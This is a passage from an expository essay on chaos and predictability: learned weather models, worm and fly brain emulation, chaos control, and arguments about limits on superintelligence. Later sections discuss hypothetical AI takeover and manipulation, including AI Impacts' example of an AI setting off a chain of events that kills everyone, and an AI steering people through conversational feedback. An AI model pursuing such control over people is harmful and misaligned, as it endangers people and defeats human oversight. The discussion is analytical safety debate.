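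They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. After ten days, the adjusted forecasts had on average 86 per cent less error than forecasts from the original starting states, and the smallest reduction was 77 per cent. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and adjusted the starting state to fit 32 days of weather. Meteorologists commonly call a forecast useful while the correlation between its predicted departures from the seasonal average and the actual ones is at least 0.6. These forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed above that level for 27.5 days.

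The adjustments were about the size of the usual uncertainty in atmospheric measurements. Vonich and Hakim concluded that the large-scale atmosphere is probably predictable for at least 30 days, and that the fast growth of small errors may have only a weak effect on it. If so, the lack of a butterfly effect in learned models would be less of a defect.

This method searches for a shadow, like the choice of x₀ for the doubling rule, and has the same weakness. It also requires data on the later weather, so it is not a forecast in the ordinary sense. A starting state can keep a model close to the real weather by cancelling the model's future errors, without being any closer to the true state of the atmosphere. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu, the error after four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Some of that gap has technical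 causes. For example, Pangu can use only one of the two atmospheric states that GraphCast takes as input, and it works on a finer grid.

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state unchanged for 36 dates in 2017 and adjusted GraphCast instead, with a separate correction for each date. Changing about 90,000 numbers, equal to a quarter of one per cent of the network's size, reduced the error after ten days by 86 per cent, about as much as adjusting the starting state did. A good fit to past weather therefore cannot show whether the original error lay in the measurements or in the model.

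They then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu's forecasts. The table shows how much the adjusted starting state, used without any correction to GraphCast, reduced the error in large-scale pressure patterns over ten days.

| | Error reduction in GraphCast | Error reduction in Pangu |
|---|---|---|
| Without the check against Pangu | 79% | 14% |
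| With the check | 31% | 21% |

When GraphCast used its own correction as well, its error still fell by 75 per cent. Much of the original improvement therefore probably came from compensating for GraphCast's faults. Some of the rest may come from compensating for errors that the two models share, since both were trained on the same reanalysis. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain of their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result, and they do not determine where shadowing ends and overfitting begins. These experiments cannot settle whether the two-week limit is too short.

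### Records, rare storms and long-run statistics

According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, one known weakness of learned models is that they fail to forecast unprecedented extremes, meaning weather beyond anything in their training data. They cite a 2026 study by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues, which found that conventional models forecast record-breaking extremes better than learned ones. A learned model can therefore have a smaller average error than a conventional one and still forecast worse on the days when people most need a warning.

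An event that is new in one region may have happened elsewhere. Y. Qiang Sun, Hassanzadeh and others studied the unprecedented rain that fell on Dubai in 2024 and tropical cyclones outside the training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude from this work that learned models can use dynamically similar events in other parts of the world. That makes the effective training record much richer than 40 years of weather in one place, but it doesn't help with a storm that has no counterpart anywhere.

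Learned models have a mixed record on statistics too. Many smooth out small features. Pangu loses much of the wind's energy at scales below about 500 km within the first day, and models of its type tend to underestimate extreme wind and rain. Three of the newer models that Chen and colleagues tested, all purely data-driven, have realistic amounts of energy at each scale but do not move it from small scales to large ones as the atmosphere does. NeuralGCM, which combines a conventional fluid solver with a neural network, reproduces that movement but has too little energy at scales of a few hundred kilometres and below.

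Some models break down over longer periods. GraphCast, for example, becomes unstable in forecasts of more than about 45 days. Learned models designed to imitate climate simulations do better, and according to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, they can closely reproduce key climate statistics of those simulations. The same researchers warn against relying on such models to project climate change, because simplified learned models that omit some variables have failed to reproduce how a system responds when outside conditions change.

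## Copying a nervous system

Learned weather models can leave out much of the atmosphere's mechanism because researchers can train them on decades of weather records. Nobody has comparable records of a brain, so researchers who want to reproduce one mostly start from its parts, the nerve cells (*neurons*) and their connections. They aim for an emulation in Rapaport's sense, though *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) requires the internal causes to match only down to a chosen level of detail.

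### What the worm's wiring diagram leaves out

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram, or *connectome*, after about 15 years of slicing worms, photographing the slices with an electron microscope and tracing each neuron by hand. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, at which one neuron releases a substance that acts on another, and about 600 gap junctions, through which current passes directly between cells. Forty years later, no model reproduces everything the worm does, which includes searching for food, learning to avoid harmful smells and sleeping.

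The diagram does not show whether a connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, so two circuits with the same wiring can behave differently. Suppose two neurons each have a synapse onto the other. If both synapses excite, activity in one neuron activates the other, and the pair can stay active long after the stimulus ends. If both inhibit, the more active neuron silences the other.

The strength of a connection is uncertain too, because the size and number of synapses indicate it only roughly. Neurons also differ in their ion channels, the pores that determine how a cell's voltage responds to input. Researchers have directly measured only a few of the worm's channel types.

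Some signals bypass the wiring. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can affect distant cells over periods from seconds to hours. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring suggested, because neurons also communicate outside their synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides yet.

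There is also no single correct wiring diagram. White's diagram combined parts of several animals, and later work found that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. Both worms function, so ordinary behaviour can't depend on every connection, but nobody knows which ones matter.

### Two simulated worms

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole animal. Its 2018 overview, *OpenWorm*, describes joining c302, a model of the nervous system, to Sibernetic, a model of the body moving through fluid or gel. Where measurements of ion channels were missing, the team used values from other species. The simulated worm can crawl, but at the time of the overview its neurons drove its muscles without feedback from the body. The team still aimed to simulate how the worm follows smells, seeks a preferred temperature and learns.

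BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, added that feedback. It models 136 neurons in detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm senses its surroundings and moves towards food in a realistic zigzag. Its forward movement got worse when the researchers removed the synapses or the gap junctions, so the network contributes to the behaviour.

Zhao and colleagues checked their neuron models against electrical recordings from five cells and gave the other neurons settings according to their function. They then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between neurons' activity roughly matched those in a real worm. The mean squared error in these correlations was 0.076, which means a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Because the synapses were fitted to these correlations, the match is weaker evidence than a successful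 prediction would be. The model also leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons, and its only behaviour is chemotaxis, the movement towards food.

Simeon and colleagues took the opposite approach and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modelling the cells. The networks predicted the worms' neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. The researchers estimated, from how quickly errors fell as the training data grew, that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from some 8,400 worms. This estimate assumes that the trend continues, which it would not if noise or chaos limited prediction first.

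### The fly's brain in a computer

The fruit fly's brain is more than 400 times larger, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Researchers published a complete map of a female's brain in 2024. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced a map of a male's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the female map into a working model in 2024. They used *leaky integrate-and-fire* neurons, a very simple type that produces spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which most neurons signal. The voltage V of neuron i follows

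τ dVᵢ/dt = −(Vᵢ − V₀) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ

where V₀ is the resting voltage, τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to it, sⱼ is the recent signal from neuron j, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from j to i. When Vᵢ reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. Shiu and his co-authors based each strength on the number of synapses. They chose its sign, excitatory or inhibitory, according to the signalling substance that software had inferred from the microscope images.

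They then activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and recorded which other neurons responded. They also silenced simulated neurons to predict which ones a fly needs to start feeding. When researchers switched the corresponding neurons on or off in living flies, the results largely matched the predictions. The model also reproduced a circuit that flies use to groom their antennae.

These are good results for such a simple model. But in *Connectomes*, a review of the field, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) point out that any mistake about the sign of a connection carries over into the simulated activity. They consider models of this type reliable for populations of neurons but not for single cells.

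In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues modelled 64 types of neuron in the part of the brain that detects motion. They took the network's connections from the connectome and set the properties of its neurons and synapses by training it to detect motion in moving images. The training used no recordings of neural activity, yet the model's responses matched measurements from living flies across dozens of experimental conditions. Kyllmann and Keesey see the need for training as clear evidence that wiring limits a network's activity without determining it.

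A connectome can also lead to discoveries. Pugliese and colleagues simulated the male fly's nerve cord and predicted that activating DNb08, a neuron whose function nobody had tested, would cause rhythmic leg movements. When researchers activated it in living flies, the flies' legs moved rhythmically.

### The "uploaded" fly

On 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg, head of Eon Systems, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. In a video, a virtual fly walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and began to eat. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy".

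Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), followed two days later and is much more cautious. The team, which includes Shiu, had connected his brain model to an existing virtual body. Every 15 milliseconds, simulated tastes and touches activate sensory neurons in the brain model. The program then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. In the simulation, for example, two of them control turning and another controls forward speed. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons.

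Separate controllers translate the brain model's commands, such as "turn left", into leg movements. Other researchers had trained these controllers to imitate the gait of real flies. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. The model also receives visual signals, but they have little influence on what the fly does. The model does not include hunger or learning. Eon Systems concludes that the work does not prove that wiring alone can reproduce a fly's full range of behaviour.

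The technical account does not report a test that produced the 91 per cent figure. Fanatical Futurist (2026), a technology website, gives 95 per cent for Shiu's earlier model, which had no body. Both figures probably come from checks of that model's predictions about feeding and grooming, not from a comparison of the virtual fly with a living one.

*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) shows that a virtual fly's ability to walk is little evidence that the simulated brain connected to it is an accurate copy of a fly's. The researchers connected a simulated worm brain to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's neural activity into leg movements. The fly walked, even though worms have no legs. The researchers suggest that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well in place of the worm brain, because all the learning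 took place in the translating network.

In the published reviews, the paper's peer reviewers asked for a test of this that replaced or shuffled the worm's connections. One reviewer noted that worms produce rhythmic movements, so the translator may have used a real rhythm from the worm's circuits. The experiment does not test Eon's model directly, but it shows that a realistic gait can come almost entirely from the trained parts of a system.

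No comparable wiring diagram exists for a mouse. The largest piece that researchers have mapped in detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. Anyone who simulates a whole mouse brain today therefore has to infer most of its connections from general rules.

### How many neurons to record

In 2025 Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied how far a connectome determines a network's activity. They used one simulated network, the "teacher", in place of a brain, and trained a "student" that had the same connections but unknown cell properties. The student could learn the teacher's task while its neurons behaved quite differently from the teacher's. When it also had to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of its other neurons usually came to match too. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between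 Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* describes the same pattern in theoretical work on connectomes.

A rough count shows why a few recordings can be enough. A network of 1,000 neurons has up to a million connection strengths. If the connectome supplies these and each neuron has two unknown properties, only 2,000 numbers remain unknown. Each recording helps determine many of them, because every neuron's activity depends on the activity of other neurons.

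A real brain is harder to copy. The student's neurons followed the same type of equation as the teacher's, but nobody knows the right equations for every cell in a fly. Synapse counts also give only approximate connection strengths, so many of the million numbers remain uncertain.

### A level at which detail averages out

Shiu's model treats each neuron as a single point, while BAAIWorm includes ion channels. Neither model tracks individual molecules. Leaving out finer levels of detail works only if their effects average out, a condition researchers call *scale separation*. In their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom doubted that emulation would be feasible if the brain lacks scale separation.

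Suppose a patch of cell membrane has 10,000 ion channels, each open half of the time at random. The fraction open at any moment then typically differs from one half by only

√(½ × ½ / 10,000) = 0.005

so a model can use the average and ignore the individual channels. But if the neuron's voltage is just below its threshold, half a per cent can decide whether it fires. What happens next depends on whether the rest of the network dampens that difference or amplifies it.

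In 2010 Michael London and colleagues estimated that a single extra spike in a neuron of a rat's cortex causes about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connects to, so the exact timing of spikes there is very sensitive to small disturbances. They concluded that the cortex probably relies on firing rates, or on many neurons firing together, because single spikes would be too unreliable. If so, detail may still average out at the level of groups of neurons.

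### Chaos and the near-critical brain

Heninger, who made the pinball argument, also applied chaos to brains in his work for AI Impacts. The group's *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives the typical Lyapunov time of chaotic neurons as less than a second. The argument is that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows will stop matching the original within about a second. If chaos occurs at every scale from molecules upwards, the details don't average out at any scale, and nobody can predict what a particular brain will do.

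The measurements come from a companion page, AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023). In a group of neurons from a guinea pig's brainstem, errors double every 5 to 10 milliseconds. During an epileptic seizure, they double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. The retina's response to a flashing light becomes chaotic if the light flashes fast enough. At up to 9 flashes a second, the retina responds to each flash in the same way. Above 9, its response repeats every second flash, above 12 every fourth, and above 15 it becomes chaotic.

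Predictions can stay accurate for more than a second even when the Lyapunov time is shorter than that, because how long they last also depends on how precise the copy is. An error of one part in a billion has to double about 30 times before it is as large as the signal. At the rates above, that takes 0.15 to 0.3 seconds in the guinea pig's neurons and 9 to 15 seconds in a seizure. Heninger's broader point still holds after this correction, because 15 seconds is far too short to predict somebody's day.

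It is less certain that healthy brains are chaotic as a whole. AI Impacts reports a dispute over normal EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity through the scalp. Some researchers see signs of chaos in them, but others have shown that noise can produce the same signs. The evidence for chaos is clear only for seizures.

Another body of evidence suggests that healthy brains operate near a *critical point*, the boundary between two kinds of behaviour. One version concerns how activity spreads. If each spike triggers σ further spikes on average, activity dies out when σ is below 1 and grows when σ is above 1. For σ below 1, a single spike leads to a total of

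1 + σ + σ² + … = 1/(1 − σ)

spikes, counting itself, or 50 if σ is 0.98. In 2003 John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz found bursts of activity in slices of rat cortex whose sizes followed the pattern expected at σ = 1. Other processes can produce a similar pattern, so this is suggestive but not conclusive.

The other version concerns the boundary between stability and chaos, where the Lyapunov exponent is zero. Daniel Toker and colleagues (2022) tested recordings from the cortex of people and macaques for chaos, and found that slow electrical activity stays close to this boundary during normal waking and moves away from it under anaesthesia and in seizures. Simulated networks with the wiring of mouse cortex, or of the whole mouse brain in less detail, are not chaotic, but their neurons are highly simplified.

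The two boundaries can be in different places. Extra spikes in some neurons can offset missing spikes in others, so the total activity stays steady while the detailed pattern diverges. London's result and Toker's are therefore compatible. Slow activity across large areas may be predictable for longer than individual spikes. But even a brain without chaos would drift from its copy, because random noise in its cells and differences between what it and the copy see and hear keep adding new errors.

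### Missing data or a limit in principle

AI Impacts counts the lack of a working simulated worm as evidence that emulation is harder than people thought, though it acknowledges that funding was part of the problem.

A simpler explanation is that nobody has measured most of the chemical signals, or the signs and strengths of most connections between neurons, that a model of the worm needs, though researchers could. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed activating every neuron in turn to work out how each responds to its inputs. This would take thousands of hours of experiments. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

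Some of the missing data may remain impossible to collect in mammals. The most complete recordings so far cover about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will stay extremely difficult for physical reasons. They suggest learning from small animals how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, and then applying those rules to larger brains, but nobody has shown that this works.

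Researchers also do not know which details a model needs. Kyllmann and Keesey list gap junctions, neuropeptides and other chemical signals, changes in synapses, and glia, the non-neuronal cells that help regulate synapses. Adding these to a model and testing whether its predictions improve would show which of them matter. If every finer level of detail changed the behaviour, scale separation would fail and no amount of data would be enough.

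Predicting one particular brain for long looks impossible in principle wherever small differences grow quickly. Even the original brain, if restarted from exactly the same state, would soon behave differently because of random molecular motion. A forecast of an individual brain can therefore fail even if a copy of it behaves like a normal member of the species. AI Impacts accepts that a model might produce human-like behaviour by sampling from the right probabilities, but warns that these probabilities may themselves change chaotically.

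Current methods of mapping synapses also require researchers to kill the animal and slice its brain. If they want to copy a particular animal, they must first make every recording they will need to check the copy.

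## Acting without predicting

People can control many things that they cannot predict for long. If a one-metre stick is balanced upright on a motionless palm and leans by a tenth of a degree, it falls over in about two seconds, because its tilt doubles roughly every 0.18 seconds. But a practised person can hold it up for minutes by watching it and moving the hand under it. This is called *feedback*. The person measures the error, acts to reduce it and measures again. Each correction only has to deal with the error that has grown since the last one, so the person doesn't need to know where the stick would be a minute from now.

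### Holding a chaotic system in place

Errors near an upright stick's balance point grow exponentially, as they do in a chaotic system, although the stick is not chaotic. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed that feedback can control chaotic systems too. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many repeating trajectories mixed in with the irregular ones. The cycle 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 of the doubling rule is an example. These repeating trajectories are unstable, so the system never stays on one for long. In the paper's method, known as OGY, the controller picks one of them, waits until the system comes close to it, and then makes small changes to an adjustable setting to keep the system there.

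Khovanov, Khovanova and McClintock's *Noise-induced failures of chaos stabilization* applies the method to the logistic map, x → rx(1 − x). The map appeared earlier with r = 4; here r is 3.8, which also gives chaos. If x is exactly x* = 1 − 1/r, or about 0.737, it stays there, but each step multiplies a small error by about −1.8. If x starts 0.005 too high, it is 0.009 too low after one step, 0.05 too high after four and 0.33 too low after seven.

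Suppose the controller can change r slightly at every step. A change of Δr moves the next value of x by about x*(1 − x*)Δr, or 0.194 Δr. To cancel the expected error of −1.8(x − x*), the controller sets

Δr = (1.8 / 0.194)(x − x*) ≈ 9.3 (x − x*)

When x is 0.005 too high, this raises r by 0.046. The next value is then only 0.0002 too low, and the one after that is off by less than a millionth.

The controller acts only when x is within 0.01 of the target and waits the rest of the time, so it never changes r by more than about 2.4 per cent. If the values of x were spread evenly over their range, about one in forty would be close enough. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) describes a similar demonstration on the Hénon map, a chaotic rule with two variables. The system wandered for 86 steps, after which changes of less than 1 per cent held it in place. Smaller corrections mean a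 longer wait. Cutting the largest allowed correction to a tenth of its size makes the average wait on the Hénon map about 15 times longer, according to the formula Ott and colleagues derived.

Random noise can break the control. Khovanov and colleagues find that a failure comes from a single large kick rather than a build-up of small ones, because each correction removes almost all of the earlier error. If the kicks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.0025, one of them pushes x out of the controlled range about once in 16,000 steps. Doubling the standard deviation raises this to about once in 22 steps.

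The controller does not need the equation, much as people do not need to know Newton's laws to balance a stick. It can estimate the two numbers it uses, −1.8 and 0.194, from the system's behavior near the target. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, 2006), an encyclopedia article with the same title as the 1990 paper, lists experiments in which researchers controlled lasers, chemical reactions and heart tissue this way.

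Chaos can even be useful to the person controlling a system. In Ott's example of a chaotic chemical reactor, the average output is, under suitable conditions, a weighted average of the outputs of its repeating trajectories. Some of these trajectories must therefore produce more than the average, and an operator can increase output by making small adjustments to a single valve to keep the reactor on one of them.

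### A comet on leftover fuel

OGY stops small changes from growing, but a controller can also exploit their growth. In the pinball game, where an error grows at least fivefold with each bounce, a deliberate nudge of a tenth of a millimetre moves the ball by more than a centimetre three bounces later. Researchers call this *targeting*. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) showed that it works in a simple class of chaotic systems, even with some noise. Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000) write in *The control of chaos* that targeting can also make the wait before OGY takes over orders of magnitude shorter.

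NASA used the same sensitivity to send the first spacecraft to a comet. In 1982 its scientists began planning to reach the comet Giacobini–Zinner, which was due in 1985. A new launch would have been expensive, but a probe called ISEE-3 was still in space after an earlier mission, with a little fuel left. Robert Farquhar and colleagues designed a complicated route through the gravitational fields of the Earth and the Moon that the probe could follow with that fuel. Finally, the probe passed very close to the Moon, whose gravity threw it out of the Earth–Moon system towards the comet. According to Ott, the mission succeeded only because the probe's free motion was chaotic.

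The planners still had to predict where each small push would lead. They could because the law of gravity is known and errors in the probe's orbit grew slowly enough for them to plan each stage. Targeting requires a forecast that stays accurate only until the next chance to correct the course.

### What feedback needs

A controller has to measure and act before the error grows too large. People take about 0.2 seconds to react to something they see. In that time the tilt of a one-metre stick roughly doubles, while the tilt of a pencil grows about sixfold, which is why a pencil is much harder to balance.

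Delay has a similar effect on the logistic map. Suppose the controller works from a measurement that is one step old and makes its correction proportional to the error it sees. It can hold the target only if errors less than double at each step. The map's errors grow by a factor of 1.8, just under that limit, and even the best setting reduces them by only about 10 per cent per step in the long run. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, deal with fast systems by calculating each correction one or more cycles ahead. A short forecast can therefore make up for some of a controller's delay, and the forecast can be cruder if the controller is faster.

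Reacting quickly doesn't help without sufficient means to act. People can influence the weather a little by seeding clouds, but AI Impacts points out that controlling it would require adjusting the inputs every day. Systems with many interacting parts also need corrections in many places. In 2000, Boccaletti and colleagues called the control of patterns in spatially extended systems, such as turbulent fluids, an open question. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* notes that researchers designed the main methods for systems with few variables, whereas most complex systems have many.

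The target must also be one that the controller can hold. OGY needs only tiny corrections because its target is already a possible trajectory of the system. Holding the system anywhere else can take a large, continuous force. If r in the logistic map drifted from 3.8 to 3.9, keeping x at its old target would take a permanent correction of −0.1 to r, which is more than the controller's limit of about 0.093. The controller would have to find the new repeating value and target it instead. When a system's rule keeps changing, as it may in an economy, the controller has to relearn the rule faster than it changes.

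### Does chaos limit a very intelligent agent?

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos sets an upper limit on some abilities. They define a superintelligence as anything with unlimited thinking power, memory and computing speed that still obeys the laws of physics. They argue that even such an agent could not forecast a chaotic system for long, and that more intelligence becomes much less useful without better predictions to plan with.

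They concede that the statistics of simple chaotic systems often remain predictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. But they name two kinds of chaos in which even the statistics can be unpredictable. In one, the statistics change unpredictably over time. In the other, the system can settle into quite different patterns of behaviour depending on exactly how it starts.

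A small advantage in foresight can produce a large advantage in results. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) estimates that a chess player who finds a better move only 5 per cent of the time, and never makes a worse one, wins 60 to 70 per cent of games. Yet the paper suggests that superintelligent machines may be only minimally more capable than people, partly because better measurement extends the forecast of a chaotic system only slowly. The paper is right about forecasts, but it measures intelligence by the ability to predict, which can miss much of the effect on results.

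Critics of Heninger and Johnson reply that being unable to forecast a system does not by itself limit what someone can achieve in it. Pinball is a good example because Heninger himself describes how experts play it. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that score points and return it to the flippers. They score mostly in the predictable parts of the table, so the ball's chaotic motion between the disks hardly affects their scores.

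When an unstable process is unavoidable, fast control may be enough to stabilize it. The hot plasma in a fusion reactor would escape almost at once if left alone, but fast magnetic controllers keep it in place. A pendulum can even stand upright without any measurement if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough.

An agent can also choose plans that do not depend on an impossible prediction. Nobody can predict where a hurricane will come ashore three years from now, but a government can stop subsidising houses on exposed coasts. Someone with a superintelligent adviser could ask it for plans that work in any weather.

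These replies show that unpredictable systems are not necessarily uncontrollable, but they do not show that every goal can be achieved despite the chaos. In the successful examples, the controller can measure and respond quickly, or it has a safe region to stay in. An agent that starts a long chain of events and then can no longer observe or influence it has neither advantage. AI Impacts gives the example of an AI that makes one remark to a person, which slightly changes that person's tone of voice and eventually leads to the construction of factories that kill everyone. Chaos rules out a plan of that kind, but not a plan whose author can watch what happens and intervene again, although rivals can do the same.

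Heninger and Johnson also suggest that if some human behaviour is inherently unpredictable, a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person. Critics answer that people already manipulate one another without being able to predict each other in detail. Conversation gives speakers feedback, so they can see how a listener reacts to one remark and adjust the next. Neither side offers measurements. AI Impacts proposes looking at how well the most effective human brainwashing works, but says it has not done so.

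Humans manage to plan in the same chaotic world, so chaos alone doesn't show that machines can't do much better than humans. That conclusion would follow only if people had already found most of the predictability and control the world allows, and nobody has shown whether they have.

### Skill over long horizons

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman make the more limited claim that extra skill at processing information helps less as the time horizon gets longer. Sophisticated models beat simple ones at forecasting tomorrow's weather, but far enough ahead, no model does better than a rule of thumb. They therefore expect AI to have a much larger advantage over people as an engineer than as a chief executive.

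Barak and Edelman conclude that jobs with longer horizons depend less on the kind of ability measured by the Swedish army's entrance tests. As evidence, they cite the average scores of Swedish men in different jobs. Doctors scored 7.4, economists 7.0, and lawyers and judges 6.8. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored 6.7, although they earned three times as much as doctors, and members of parliament scored 6.4.

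The differences are small, and there are other explanations for them. AI Impacts suggests that companies may choose leaders partly for charisma, even if their test scores are slightly lower. All these averages lie within about 1.2 standard deviations of the general average, so they are weak evidence about abilities far above the human range. AI Impacts accepts that additional intelligence is less useful when a system is chaotic. But it doubts Barak and Edelman's conclusion that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

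Barak and Edelman also compare two ways of running a company. In one, an AI adviser suggests decisions that human managers can judge by some measure, such as market share. In the other, an AI chief executive follows a long strategy that nobody can evaluate until it is complete. The adviser's approach has the advantage in an unpredictable market, because nobody can correct a strategy that produces no intermediate results. But an AI chief executive could also pursue a long-term goal without a long-term forecast, by working in short steps and revising its plans as results came in.

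### Measuring the room above human skill

AI Impacts calls the gap between human skill and the best possible skill *headroom*. Headroom differs from task to task. Noughts and crosses has none, because most people learn as children how to force a draw. Chess has a lot, as computers have shown by beating the best human players.

For a simulated task, researchers could estimate headroom directly. They could have people and machines of different sizes play the same game, while controlling how much noise it contains, and then give one very strong player advance knowledge of every random event. That player's score would indicate how much of the remaining gap is due to chance. Barak and Edelman call for related research on how noise affects *reinforcement learning*, in which a machine learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and on whether larger models handle noise better than smaller ones.

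Outside a simulation, researchers can only increase a player's skill and check whether the results keep improving. If the results level off, the cause may be the method rather than the task. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* reports that the chess program Stockfish was as likely to choose the best move after examining about 8 million positions as after examining a billion. But the paper defined the best move as the one Stockfish chose after an even longer search. It also reports that AlphaZero, a program built on a neural network, beat Stockfish decisively in a 1,000-game match, so much better play was still possible.

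Luck makes long-term tasks especially hard to test. It takes about 800 games to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting that a player wins 55 per cent of games instead of 50. Computers can play that many games of chess in a day, but nobody can run 800 comparable companies for ten years each.

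## The argument that general machine intelligence is mathematically impossible

Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody will ever build a superintelligent machine, whereas Heninger and Johnson asked what chaos would prevent one from doing. Landgrebe and Smith think engineers cannot even build a machine with the general intelligence of a crow, and that neither faster computers nor new kinds of software will change this. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019), which appeared three years before ChatGPT, gives an early version of the case. It argues that for mathematical reasons no machine can master human dialogue, and that a machine without this ability cannot have general intelligence. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025) extends the argument to the human mind as a whole.

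### The premises

The book defines an AGI as an AI whose intelligence at least equals that of humans, or which copes about as well as humans do with the problems of the world around them. Slightly shortened, and with the book's own labels, the argument runs:

- A1: Building an AGI requires technology with an intelligence at least comparable to that of humans.
- A2: The only way to engineer such technology is to write software that emulates the human neurocognitive system.
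- B1: Emulating a system's behaviour in software requires a mathematical model that can predict this behaviour.
- B2: Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- B3: The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
- B4: Therefore nobody can emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
- C: Therefore an AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith infer from this that there will be no "Singularity", a point after which machines that design ever more intelligent machines escape human control. They argue that such a machine would at first need to persuade people to help it pursue very complicated goals, which only an AGI could do.

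The conclusion follows from the premises as long as "emulate", "predict" and "complex" keep the same meaning throughout. The argument assumes nothing supernatural, since Landgrebe and Smith accept that brains obey the laws of physics. They also hold that machines will never be conscious or have a will, because nobody can model these mathematically. The argument doesn't depend on that claim, since their definition of AGI mentions neither consciousness nor will.

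### Three senses of "impossible"

Landgrebe and Smith call something *technically impossible* if today's technology cannot do it. Their example is controlled nuclear fusion that yields more energy than it uses. Better technology can make such things possible. In December 2022, a laser experiment in California released more energy from a fuel pellet than the lasers had delivered to it, though far less than they had drawn from the grid.

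Something is *physically impossible* if it would break the laws of physics. The book cites the scallop theorem, which says that a swimmer can't make progress in a very viscous fluid if its stroke looks the same when time runs backwards, like a scallop opening and closing its shell. The book states the theorem too broadly, claiming that no swimmer can make progress in such a fluid. Bacteria do so by turning a corkscrew-shaped tail.

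*Mathematical impossibility*, the book's most important sense of impossibility, means that mathematics alone rules out a solution to a precisely stated problem, so better data, hardware, software or brains would not help. The book's two examples are the halting problem and an analytical solution of the n-body problem. The second is less clear-cut, because Sundman's series solves the problem for three bodies.

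Landgrebe and Smith also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. They consider it vain to hope that new mathematics will one day permit models of the mind, or that new physics will permit perpetual motion. But conservation of energy applies to every machine, including designs nobody has thought of yet, so a physicist can reject a new design for a perpetual motion machine without studying it. The book has no comparable law about models. Rapaport describes its claim as "so difficult that it might as well be impossible". The comparison is also weak because billions of human brains are physical systems with general intelligence, while nobody has ever found a perpetual motion machine in nature.

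### Intelligence without a copy of the brain

Rapaport objects to the premise that an AGI must emulate the human neurocognitive system. He sees AI as an attempt to find out how much of cognition a computer can perform, by whatever method. Similarly, bacteria can swim even though the scallop theorem rules out one way of swimming. Human intelligence covers a range, and a machine would only have to get within it. He compares the book's argument to claiming that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, which overlooks rockets.

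The book's own definition of AGI helps its critic, because a machine qualifies if it copes with problems about as well as a person, however it does so. Landgrebe and Smith also accept that some machines outperform people at particular tasks. They call the Go program AlphaGo a stunning achievement, but say that its method works only in confined settings where rules determine everything, unlike conversations or city streets.

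They also reject other routes to AGI, such as artificial evolution and the surgical enhancement of human brains. They reject every computer-based route because, they argue, a program is a set of computable mathematical models, and such models cannot capture the complex world in which an AGI would have to act. If this is right, a machine that works quite differently from a brain would fail as well. But then the argument needs a further claim about what it takes to act in a complex world.

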